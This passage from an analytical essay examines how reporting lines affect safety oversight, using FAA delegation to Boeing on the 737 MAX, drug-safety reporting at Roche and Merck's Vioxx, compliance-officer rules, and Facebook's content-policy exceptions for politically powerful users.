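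The FAA also failed to share information internally. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft, but did not update the certification plans. The FAA office overseeing Boeing learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The group agreed, unaware of the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell their colleagues.

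According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the international review concluded that the FAA was too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about how it worked, to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work. The review found that FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the aircraft's other flight controls if they had understood the details.

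### Surveys of undue pressure

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its certification unit about "undue pressure". Of the more than 520 who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Of those who had perceived pressure, 80% had perceived it in more than one situation. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

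These percentages may not represent the whole unit, because only about a third of the representatives replied. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, while the most frightened may have stayed silent. The committee also sometimes writes that 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived it might exist. In their comments, staff mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as FAA representatives and Boeing experts. Only the role confusion clearly comes from working for both the FAA and Boeing, since a heavy workload or tight schedule would make any engineer feel rushed.

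Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, instead emphasized to Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be right, because a clear complaints procedure does little to help employees who understand it but expect to suffer for using it.

Some FAA safety staff also reported outside pressure. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit research organisation MITRE surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff. It invited all 7,147 to take part, and 1,814 replied. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately.

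One FAA employee wrote that meeting Boeing was like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Across the FAA's whole safety organisation, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% did not report them because they believed nobody would address them. Many staff thus seem to have kept quiet because they thought speaking up was useless, rather than out of fear.

The FAA's 56% and Boeing's 39% came from different questions, and the FAA staff answered after two crashes had brought fierce criticism of their agency, so the figures do not show that pressure was worse at the FAA. Still, more than half of those in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure affected safety decisions, even though Boeing neither paid nor managed them.

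### How much the reporting line explains

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. One dispute concerned the 737 MAX's rudder cable, which fragments could sever if an engine broke apart. In 1989, fragments from a failed engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, which crashed in Iowa, killing 112 people. The FAA warned Boeing in 1997 that putting new engines on the 737 would require another look at how well its controls were protected.

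When Boeing put new engines on the MAX, FAA managers offered the company a way to comply without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. In January 2017 a panel of FAA engineers and managers found that the managers' method did not meet the minimum required level of safety, but the agency's certification service accepted the design anyway. At least 18 FAA officials, four of them managers, had opposed accepting it.

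A similar dispute arose over lightning protection on the 787. Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that helped protect the wings, and made about 40 sets without it before seeking the FAA's approval. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One official told the committee's staff that Boeing had gamed the system by building the wings first, because a refusal would then cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, who headed aviation safety at the FAA, saw nothing wrong with this. He said manufacturers could build whatever they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval.

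The committee did not connect either decision to an accident, and managers may sometimes be right to overrule specialists. But these cases count against explaining the MAX disaster only by the fact that Boeing's representatives reported to Boeing. The specialists in these cases answered to the regulator and objected in writing, and Boeing still got its way by appealing to or persuading their superiors. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing also inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA ran after the crashes to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If Boeing's representatives had reported to the FAA, their superiors there would still have been open to pressure from Boeing.

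The effect of delegation on safety is also hard to measure because delegation is common and disasters are rare. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. FAA officials cited this record repeatedly after the crashes, but it is weak evidence about ODA because most of the aircraft flying in those years had designs that the FAA certified under the older system. The House committee examined only Boeing's unit, so it could not show that other companies' units had similar problems.

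The FAA also delegated an unusual amount to Boeing. It initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that it met the rules. The international review did not find this practice to be widespread. The problem may therefore have been less delegation itself than letting one company's employees decide how so much of its work would be examined.

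The reporting line best explains why the representatives' doubts went no further than Boeing. They had raised the right questions about the single sensor and the repeated activation, but only with other Boeing employees, and company procedures restricted what they could take to the FAA. A designee with a regular FAA contact would have had more chances to mention the problem, perhaps without thinking of it as a complaint.

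That might not have prevented the crashes. A representative would have had to mention the 10-second test, an FAA engineer would have had to realise what it meant for MCAS, and FAA managers would have had to support the engineer if Boeing objected. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all three would be about one in three.

Changing the reporting line would not have made Boeing's designers use both sensors, or made the FAA's offices tell each other about the redesign. The reporting line also does not explain why Boeing decided to play down MCAS. The company wanted to limit certification work and pilot training. A representative approved the decision, and one who answered to the FAA might have refused. But Boeing could then have looked for other reassuring ways to describe the system, and the FAA would still have needed engineers with enough time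 and knowledge to ask what the system did.

### The 2020 act

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which reversed some of the FAA's 2005 changes. Since 2022, a company has needed the FAA's approval for each new member it selects for a unit that certifies designs. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a member to communicate with FAA staff. The act also lets the FAA fine supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with a member's work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

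These provisions gave the FAA more say over appointments and restored its direct communication with members, but the company still sets members' pay. The FAA can veto an unsuitable candidate, but it will find it harder to notice if a company never nominates its most stubborn engineers.

Other parts of the act would have helped with MCAS regardless of whom the representatives answered to. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Before it delegates certain findings on critical design features, the FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will behave. With that rule in place, Boeing's assumption about reaction times should have come to the FAA's attention even if no representative had mentioned the simulator test.

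In the February 2021 audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general acknowledged that the FAA had begun to address undue pressure in Boeing's unit, but said it was not clear that the agency could identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

### Boeing's new reporting lines

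Boeing had already tried one remedy that did not change the reporting lines. The FAA had found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead, and in a 2015 settlement Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. This does not seem to have been enough, because in November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action over undue pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected its reply.

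After the second crash, Boeing made larger changes. In 2019 it moved all its engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Many had answered mainly to aircraft programme managers, who were responsible for costs and deadlines. The board set up a permanent safety committee, and Boeing created a product safety organisation whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and that committee. In 2021 the company separated the administration of its ODA unit from the design engineers and the business units. The following year it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser unit members could go to with concerns about their work.

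The 2020 act also ordered an expert review of companies that certify their own airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Its findings appeared in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

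The panel thought the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation remained possible, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", and that possibility affected how well members could do their work for the FAA. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Koenig (2024) described the panel's broader finding as a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over the company's safety culture.

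A furlough ranking helps decide which employees a company sends home when it has too little work. Suppose a manager ranks 20 engineers and expects to lose the bottom five. One of the engineers refused to approve a design in March, which delayed a delivery. In September the manager moves her from twelfth place to seventeenth, citing teamwork. She would find it almost impossible to prove retaliation, and the manager might sincerely believe that she is difficult to work with. Her colleagues might still conclude that she was moved down for refusing to approve the design.

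This problem is harder to fix at Boeing than at a bank. A bank's board can approve the pay and dismissal of one chief risk officer, but a board cannot sensibly do the same for 1,500 engineers. Boeing would need someone outside the design and production teams to decide the engineers' pay and rankings, and that person might rarely see their daily work.

The panel found that retaliation was possible but did not measure how often it happened. Its interviews may have understated the problem, since some employees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of the recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA, and two for both.

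Direct pressure had not disappeared by then. Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported that in September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If this is right, the member resisted and the FAA found out, which is how the system should work. But it would also mean that a colleague still thought such pressure worth trying four years after Boeing began to reorganise.

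### The FAA restores Boeing's authority

The FAA kept Boeing's certification unit but withdrew one of its important powers. It stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

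Boeing employees and FAA inspectors did the same job, which allowed a rare comparison between company and government staff. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) announced that the two groups had made comparable findings about production quality. It let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

The result is encouraging, since a unit that routinely ignored defects to speed up deliveries should have reported fewer of them in its own weeks. But Boeing had a strong reason to be careful because it knew the FAA was comparing the results. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when they knew someone might repeat their measurements, so Boeing's employees may become less careful now that the alternating weeks have ended.

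The comparison also depended on the quality of the government's own inspections, because the findings would still match if both sides missed the same defects. About a year before the alternating weeks began, an inspector general's audit found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

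Boeing's staff can stay independent more easily when they certify finished aircraft as airworthy than when they approve designs. An inspector who finds a loose fastener can show it to a sceptical manager, but an engineer who doubts that pilots will react in time is disputing a prediction. Agreement about finished aircraft is therefore weak evidence of whether Boeing's staff would now challenge another system like MCAS.

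The FAA seems to have kept more of the difficult work on designs. When it certified the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft, on August 3, 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight control software and the crew alerting system. Certification took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign an anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet.

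Boeing's schedule is getting busier. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the model to 38 aircraft a month, and that it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. The unit's members will have more aircraft to approve, and each refusal may hold up more work.

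The FAA has renewed Boeing's authorisation until 2028. Before then, the agency could check the expert panel's concern by comparing the pay rises and furlough rankings of members who had refused approvals with those of similar colleagues who had not. Refusals may be few, so a small difference could easily be due to chance, but Boeing would find a large one hard to explain.

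## How drug companies collect and pass on reports of harm

A drug company learns a good deal about a medicine's dangers only after doctors start to prescribe it, whereas an aircraft maker can test most of a design before passengers fly in it. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including a single case. When a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the reaction. The company has to hear about these cases from other people, who often report them to someone in sales.

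### One report, from the patient to the label

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a heart attack while taking a new arthritis drug, and his doctor mentions it to the company's sales representative. Under EU guidance, this counts as a valid report if she knows of an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a medicine and a suspected reaction. The time limit for telling regulators starts on the day anyone at the company learns these things, even if she doesn't mention it until her next monthly meeting.

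She has some reason to wait, because her bonus probably depends on how much the doctor prescribes, and the doctor may not enjoy answering follow-up questions about a patient. The consultation draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012) advised companies to consider training sales, marketing and legal staff whose work might affect safety reporting.

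Once a report reaches the safety department, staff record it, ask the doctor about the patient's history and other medicines, and judge how serious the reaction was. When a doctor or patient reports a reaction unprompted, EU rules treat the report as a suspicion that the drug was responsible. A company physician who thinks the patient's smoking caused the reaction can say so, but must still send the report. This rule sensibly leaves the company little discretion to withhold reports when it would be tempting to do so.

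The agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2013), a draft revision on handling reports, dealt separately with solicited reports, which come from organised programmes such as patient surveys. The company doesn't know whether it must send one of these reports to the regulator until someone judges whether the drug might have caused the event, so if nobody makes that judgement, the regulator isn't told.

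A company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sets a 15-day limit for reporting reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

A single report of a heart attack in a 58-year-old man proves very little, so safety staff at the company and the regulators look for patterns, such as more heart attacks than expected among similar patients. If they find one, an EU committee of safety experts can recommend a new warning, restrictions on use, or withdrawal of the drug. Commercial staff usually become involved again at this stage, because the company negotiates the placement and wording of a warning, and both affect sales. Sales representatives then discuss the new label with doctors, so the same representative may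 be responsible for passing on the first report and for explaining the eventual warning.

### The EU's qualified person

EU law tries to protect this process by making one named person responsible for it. Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires every company that holds a marketing authorisation to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance permanently at its disposal. This person must live and work in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety system. The company can hire an outsider for the job but cannot assign it to a department, and it remains ultimately responsible if the system fails.

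An implementing regulation of 2012 requires the company to give her enough authority to influence its safety work. According to the European Medicines Agency, this should let her:

- change the safety system and control the master file that describes it
- obtain any information she considers relevant, including from clinical trials
- trigger an audit
- contribute to plans for managing a drug's risks
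- hear early about plans to buy another company's products.

The qualified person is also the regulators' contact at any hour, and her duties include giving them any information that bears on a drug's benefits and risks, such as an alarming pattern. She therefore has more freedom to inform regulators than Boeing's representatives had during the 737 MAX project.

She has less authority over decisions. She gives "input" on risk plans and on the company's response to a new danger, but the guidance does not give her the power to stop a launch or choose the wording of a warning. The company checks her qualifications itself and can appoint or dismiss her without a regulator's approval. It must tell regulators who she is, so they could notice if it replaced her often.

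The agency's draft did not specify who the qualified person should report to. It required companies to keep an organisation chart showing who manages whom, so an inspector could see if the qualified person answered to the head of sales, but it gave the inspector no rule against that arrangement. The draft also discussed independence as a duty of regulators, whose decisions should serve only patients and public health, but set no matching duty for companies. By contrast, EU law requires data protection officers to report to the highest level of management.

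The EU has recently rewritten much of its medicines law but has not closed this gap. Implementing Regulation 2025/1466, which has applied in full since February 2026, tightened requirements on organisation, quality management and outsourcing, according to UGGC Avocats' *What does Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466 mean for pharmaceutical companies*. Parliament approved a larger reform on November 25, 2026. It enters into force on December 23, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

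The Council of the EU's (2026) final compromise text of the reform's directive keeps the qualified person's job almost unchanged. It requires a company's national contact for drug safety to report to her but does not specify who she reports to. Even the national contact may have a different boss, because in the 2012 draft "reporting" referred to safety tasks and not necessarily line management. The text does require regulators to control their own safety funds, and it bars their staff from having interests in the industry that could affect their impartiality.

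There may be a good reason the law doesn't specify whom the qualified person must report to. A company with 12 employees and one cream cannot be organized like a company with 80,000 employees, and a rule that suited both would be vague. Many large companies already put safety under a chief medical officer or head of research. But the law would allow a large company to put its qualified person under the executive who negotiates prices with governments, as long as the qualified person still had enough authority to influence the safety system. A company and an inspector could easily disagree about how much authority is enough.

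### Roche's patient support programme

In 2012, British inspectors made a routine visit to the Welwyn site of the Swiss drug company Roche. According to the European Medicines Agency, the company identified about 80,000 reports at the time of the inspection that nobody had assessed for suspected side effects. The reports came from a programme for patients in the United States. Cheng reported in *Medicine agency* (2012) that the programme helped them with health insurance problems, such as getting their medicines reimbursed.

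In market access work, an employee might learn of a patient's death when a relative rang to cancel a claim. The employee would treat the call as a reason to close the file, whereas a safety physician would want to look further into the death of someone taking the company's drug.

Roche left reports about drugs from Genentech, its American subsidiary, out of its global safety database, according to Wise (2012) in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*. The reports included 15,161 deaths. That number is less shocking than it looks, because Genentech makes cancer treatments and many people with cancer die of the disease. But someone still had to assess the reports, because a drug that killed a few extra patients would be hard to notice among so many expected deaths.

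Roche said the errors were not intentional, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* (2012), which is plausible. Drug Discovery News' *EMA acts on alleged deficiencies in Roche’s reporting of medicines safety* noted that some of the reports dated from 1997, and 80,000 reports over 15 years is roughly 100 a week. Such a steady flow looks more like the result of a programme that nobody had connected to the safety department than of repeated decisions to hide reports. Regulators may also have received some of the reports from patients' doctors.

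The European Medicines Agency (2012) opened an infringement procedure that October covering 19 of Roche's medicines. Such a procedure could lead to a fine of up to 5% of a company's EU sales. A year later, regulators had found further unreported side effects but were not withdrawing any of the drugs, according to RAPS (2013), a society for people who work in drug regulation.

The known harm to patients was small, perhaps because the drugs were no more dangerous than everyone thought, but Roche could not have known that without reading the reports. A better reporting line for its qualified person would probably not have helped by itself, because she could hardly demand reports from a programme that she did not know was collecting them. She also needed a list of every programme in which the company spoke to patients, and the power to make the commercial departments running them send her what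 patients told them.

### Vioxx

At Merck, the American company that sold the painkiller Vioxx, warnings of harm reached people who understood them. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck hoped it would cause fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers, and in a large trial called VIGOR it did. But more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on the older painkiller it was compared with.

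| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Result, Vioxx against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, ended 2000 | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | Naproxen, an older painkiller | 20 heart attacks against 4 |
| Two trials in Alzheimer's disease or memory loss, as Merck reported them in July 2001 | 2,142 | Placebo | 29 deaths against 17 |
| APPROVe, stopped 2004 | 2,586 with a history of bowel polyps | Placebo | 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events against 26 |

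The article on VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The other three happened after Merck's cut-off date for heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, objecting that some of the authors had known about the three cases in time to include them. Merck and the academic authors replied that they had followed the plan for the analysis. Omitting the three cases made the difference look smaller, although 17 against 4 was already alarming.

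Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had no effect on them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not test this claim. For naproxen alone to explain the difference between 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were so few heart attacks that the published figures were also compatible with naproxen preventing as few as 30%, so Merck's explanation was possible, though it also suited the company. In March 2000 the head of Merck's research laboratories had written in an email that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that he thought Vioxx's mechanism explained them. Merck's defenders called this a first reaction, which he revised after studying the evidence on naproxen.

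An outside safety board monitored the VIGOR trial while it ran. National Public Radio reported that by November 1999 the board knew of 79 patients on Vioxx who had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The board let the trial continue and asked for a plan to analyse heart problems. Its chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, owned about $73,000 of Merck shares with his wife and agreed to do paid consulting for Merck around the time the trial ended. He said he had always used his independent medical judgement.

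He may well have done so. Other members agreed to continue, and stopping in December would have brought the result forward by only about three months. But Merck could easily have found a chairman who owned no Merck shares. Because it did not, nobody can tell whether his interests influenced the decision.

The death figures from the Alzheimer's trials depended on which deaths Merck counted. The table covers only deaths while patients were taking their tablets or shortly afterwards. In an April 2001 analysis by Merck that also counted later deaths among patients who had stopped treatment, patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. In 2008 two academics, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, reported from court documents that Merck had not given the FDA this analysis promptly. Merck denied misleading the agency. Neither method is dishonest in itself, but people who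 become ill often stop taking a drug before they die, so leaving out later deaths can hide a danger.

### Marketing's part in Vioxx

Merck's marketing division controlled a trial of Vioxx called ADVANTAGE. The trial enrolled about 5,500 patients, and Merck presented it as a study of how well the stomach tolerated the drug. Kevin Hill, Harlan Krumholz and two colleagues examined internal documents and concluded in 2008 that the division had designed the trial to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. The division also collected and analysed the data, which included patients' deaths.

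The *New York Times* reported in 2005 that a Merck scientist had judged that one woman in the trial probably died of a heart attack, and that a more senior scientist had asked for the cause to be listed as unknown to avoid raising concerns. The cause may have been uncertain. Scientists who have spent ten years on a drug can want it to be safe as much as any sales manager does, and a rule against reporting to marketing would not have covered this exchange because both people worked in research.

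In 2001 Merck also told its sales representatives not to bring up VIGOR with doctors and gave them a card of more reassuring figures from other trials, according to documents that Congressman Henry Waxman's staff released in 2005. The FDA warned Merck in September 2001 that its promotion played down the heart risk. The label did not describe the VIGOR heart attacks until April 2002, two years after Merck learned of them.

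Merck had a serious defence. It had sent the VIGOR results to the FDA and announced them in 2000, had found no extra risk when it pooled its trials against placebo, and was already running longer trials. When the safety board for APPROVe recommended stopping that trial in September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide within about a week, giving up $2.5 billion a year in sales. A former federal judge investigated and concluded that Merck's managers had acted in good faith, but Merck's board had hired him and had a strong interest in that conclusion. Merck paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the patients' lawsuits without admitting fault.

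Much of the criticism comes from people with interests of their own. Psaty and Kronmal had worked as experts for patients suing Merck, and lawyers in those suits had asked Krumholz to testify, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *No early warning system*. Lawyers for the patients looked for damaging documents among about 20 million pages, a figure from Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. Almost any large company would look bad after such a search. But the trial results do not depend on which documents the lawyers chose. The APPROVe trial found roughly seven extra clotting events a year for every 1,000 people taking the drug.

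### The two offices inside the FDA

The FDA had no commercial interest in Vioxx, but it had approved the drug. Its Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do about those already on sale. A separate Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm and advised the Office of New Drugs, but could not order a warning or a withdrawal. An official who accepted the safety office's advice might have to admit that his own office had approved a dangerous drug.

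David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's safety office, studied the records of about 1.4 million patients in California and found that high doses of Vioxx more than tripled the risk of serious heart disease. He told a Senate committee in November 2004 that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions and that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. His superiors described the same events as ordinary scientific criticism. An outsider cannot easily tell which account is right, since a reviewer who wants weaker wording may be protecting the agency or correcting an overstatement.

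The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more concerned about the arrangement than about any one dispute. It reported in 2006 that the safety office had no decision-making power, often did not learn what happened to its recommendations, and had gone through eight directors in ten years.

The FDA's funding worsened the imbalance between its approval and safety offices. Since 1992, drug companies had paid the agency fees in return for deadlines on reviewing new drugs, and for the first ten years it could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The approval office therefore grew, with targets for speed, while the safety office had to compete for the rest of the budget.

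Congress has split other regulators in two to deal with such conflicts. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine preferred to keep the FDA's two offices together but make them more equal. It reasoned that the people who approved a drug know it best, and that what they learned before approval should inform how others monitor it afterwards. It recommended that the offices share authority over safety decisions after approval and that a member of the safety office join the team reviewing each new drug. It also recommended a fixed six-year term for the FDA's commissioner, more money for safety and stronger legal powers.

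Congress adopted part of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The act let the FDA order a company to run a safety study after approval, change a label or restrict how doctors use a drug, and fine companies that refused. It also required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million people for signs of harm. When the FDA decides whether a drug needs special restrictions, the act requires it to consult both the office that reviews the drug and the office responsible for the drug's safety after approval, but it does not give the two offices joint authority. The FDA went somewhat further on its own in 2009, when the two offices signed an agreement that gave the safety office a larger part in decisions and the lead on some of them.

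The new powers might have mattered more for Vioxx than the agreement. In 2001 the FDA already wanted a warning about heart attacks, but had to negotiate the wording with Merck for months. If the safety office had been in charge, it would have faced the same negotiation.

### Compliance officers and the lawyers above them

American health authorities have given much more explicit advice about another kind of employee, the compliance officer, who checks whether a hospital or drug company obeys the rules on matters such as billing and promotion. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who polices fraud against public health programmes, has warned since 1998 against placing this officer under the organisation's chief lawyer or finance chief. General guidance from the same office in November 2023 recommends that the officer report either directly to the board or to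 the chief executive with independent access to the board.

The chief lawyer's job is to defend the company. If the compliance officer finds that representatives have been promoting a drug for unapproved uses, the lawyer may want to write down as little as possible and keep the matter confidential. For the finance chief, stopping the practice reduces revenue, and reporting it may mean repaying the government. Either executive might give the company good advice, but the board should also hear the compliance officer's findings before either of them deals with the matter.

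A compliance officer can ask for legal advice without the chief lawyer setting her pay, though some companies object that compliance is largely a legal subject and that an officer who works apart from the lawyers will make mistakes or duplicate their work. A better objection is that chief executives care about revenue too. The guidance partly addresses this by giving the officer direct access to the board, but an officer who bypasses the chief executive still has to work for him afterward.

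The guidance is voluntary, but settlements have made it binding on some companies. A company convicted of health care fraud can lose the right to sell to Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, and few drug companies could survive that loss. To avoid it, companies sign corporate integrity agreements, which usually last five years and carry daily fines for breaches.

In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in a settlement largely over its promotion of Bextra, a painkiller of the same type as Vioxx. Pfizer's compliance officer had reported to the general counsel. The company signed an integrity agreement that required the officer to report to the chief executive and not be subordinate to the general counsel or finance chief. Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, explained that lawyers tell a company whether it can do something, while compliance staff tell it whether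 it should, and that senior managers ought to hear both. Merck also signed an integrity agreement in 2011, when it paid $950 million to settle claims over its promotion of Vioxx.

These agreements concern whether companies obey the law, not whether their drugs are safe. A company can follow every rule on promotion and still sell a drug with an undiscovered risk. Lawful conduct and drug safety overlap when representatives mislead doctors about a danger, as the FDA accused Merck's representatives of doing.

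### Whether the rules protect patients

Nobody seems to have compared companies whose qualified persons report to different executives, so the absence of an EU rule on reporting lines may do no harm. Regulators could make a rough comparison, since companies keep organisation charts for inspectors and EudraVigilance records when each report arrives. As with the banks, though, any difference might arise because careful companies choose better reporting lines.

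Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014, all due within 15 days. About 10% were late, and reports of deaths were late more often than others. Companies may have been reluctant to report deaths, but deaths also take longer to investigate. A late report is still much better than none, and the study could not include reports that companies never sent, which was the problem at Roche.

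The most relevant studies of the FDA concern review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need withdrawal or a severe warning later. FDA staff disputed their data. In 2017 Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and other treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. They found that 32% later had a notable safety problem, with a higher rate among those approved close to a deadline. These results are consistent with reviewers giving way when time runs out, though difficult cases may also take longest to review and turn out worst. Giving the safety office a larger role after approval would not remove the pressure on reviewers before approval.

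The 2007 act is even harder to judge. The FDA has issued more warnings since it passed, but more warnings could mean more danger, better detection or greater caution.

Integrity agreements have a mixed record at best. Pfizer had already signed them in 2002 and 2004, and it was illegally promoting Bextra when it signed the second. This is evidence against relying on such agreements to change a company, but not specifically against the 2009 rule on reporting lines. A long period without another scandal would not prove that the rule worked, because the 2009 agreement also introduced outside reviewers, new training and certificates that senior managers had to sign personally, any of which might make a sales director more careful.

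## Offices that both set safety rules and lobby or promote

The drug industry's rules are mostly meant to protect safety staff from people who sell. In 2020 Facebook's content policy team, which wrote the rules on hate speech and other harmful posts, reported to Joel Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush. Kaplan also oversaw the public policy team, which lobbied, and had to maintain good relations with governments. Google set up much the same arrangement when it moved its responsibility teams to global affairs.

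Critics of merging these roles tend to treat three separate claims as one. There is good evidence that merging the roles changes particular decisions, mixed evidence that it makes organisations perform worse on average, and poor evidence that splitting the roles repairs the damage.

### Facebook's exceptions for powerful users

Facebook (2019) described its content policy team as having one goal, to give people a voice in a safe environment. In June 2020 the engineering lead for civic integrity, a group that worked on political abuse of the platform, complained that the content policy team actually had two goals, to apply the company's principles on speech consistently and to anticipate how governments would react. A departing employee quoted this complaint in an internal memo, Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, apparently written that December.

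The employee listed decisions that he thought the lobbyists had swayed:

- In 2019 an outside fact-checker rated as false an anti-abortion group's video on whether abortion is ever medically necessary. Republican senators complained, and Facebook withdrew the rating under a draft policy that it seems never to have formally released.
- In early 2020 public policy staff challenged several penalties for repeatedly spreading misinformation, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart. Facebook overturned many of them. One request warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain in public about bias.
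- In July 2020 Facebook dropped a change to the groups it recommended to users, because some political publishers would have lost traffic and might have accused it of bias before the election.

He was a critic choosing his best examples, and some of the penalties may have been mistaken. The fact-checkers' own network upheld the rating of the abortion video but found that the checkers should have disclosed their ties to advocacy groups. The Facebook memo is unusually good evidence because in some cases staff had written down the political reason, whereas investigators of a bank or an aircraft maker usually have to infer the motive.

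### The dispute over Raja Singh

T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), said on Facebook that Rohingya Muslims should be shot and threatened to raze mosques. By March 2020 the company's moderation staff had concluded that he had broken its hate speech rules and qualified as a "dangerous individual". That called for a permanent ban, but he kept his account.

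The Wall Street Journal revealed this in August, and Biswas's *Is Facebook favouring the ruling BJP in India?* summarised its report. Ankhi Das, Facebook's most senior public policy executive in India, had opposed applying the rules to Singh and at least three other Hindu nationalist individuals and groups. She told staff that punishing politicians from the prime minister's party would harm the company's business in India. The country was Facebook's largest market, and the company had announced a $5.7 billion investment there in April. Singh told Biswas that his followers might have posted the hate speech and that someone had hacked his official page in 2018.

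Facebook's managers assured staff that political affiliation did not influence such decisions, and that the public policy team in India gave its views but did not have the final say. *Integrity or Influence?*, a case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces this message and employees' sceptical replies, including one asking whether public policy had been the only team to object. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, had acknowledged that Das raised the political fallout of a ban. He said her opposition was not the "sole factor" in letting Singh stay, which suggests that politics did influence the decision.

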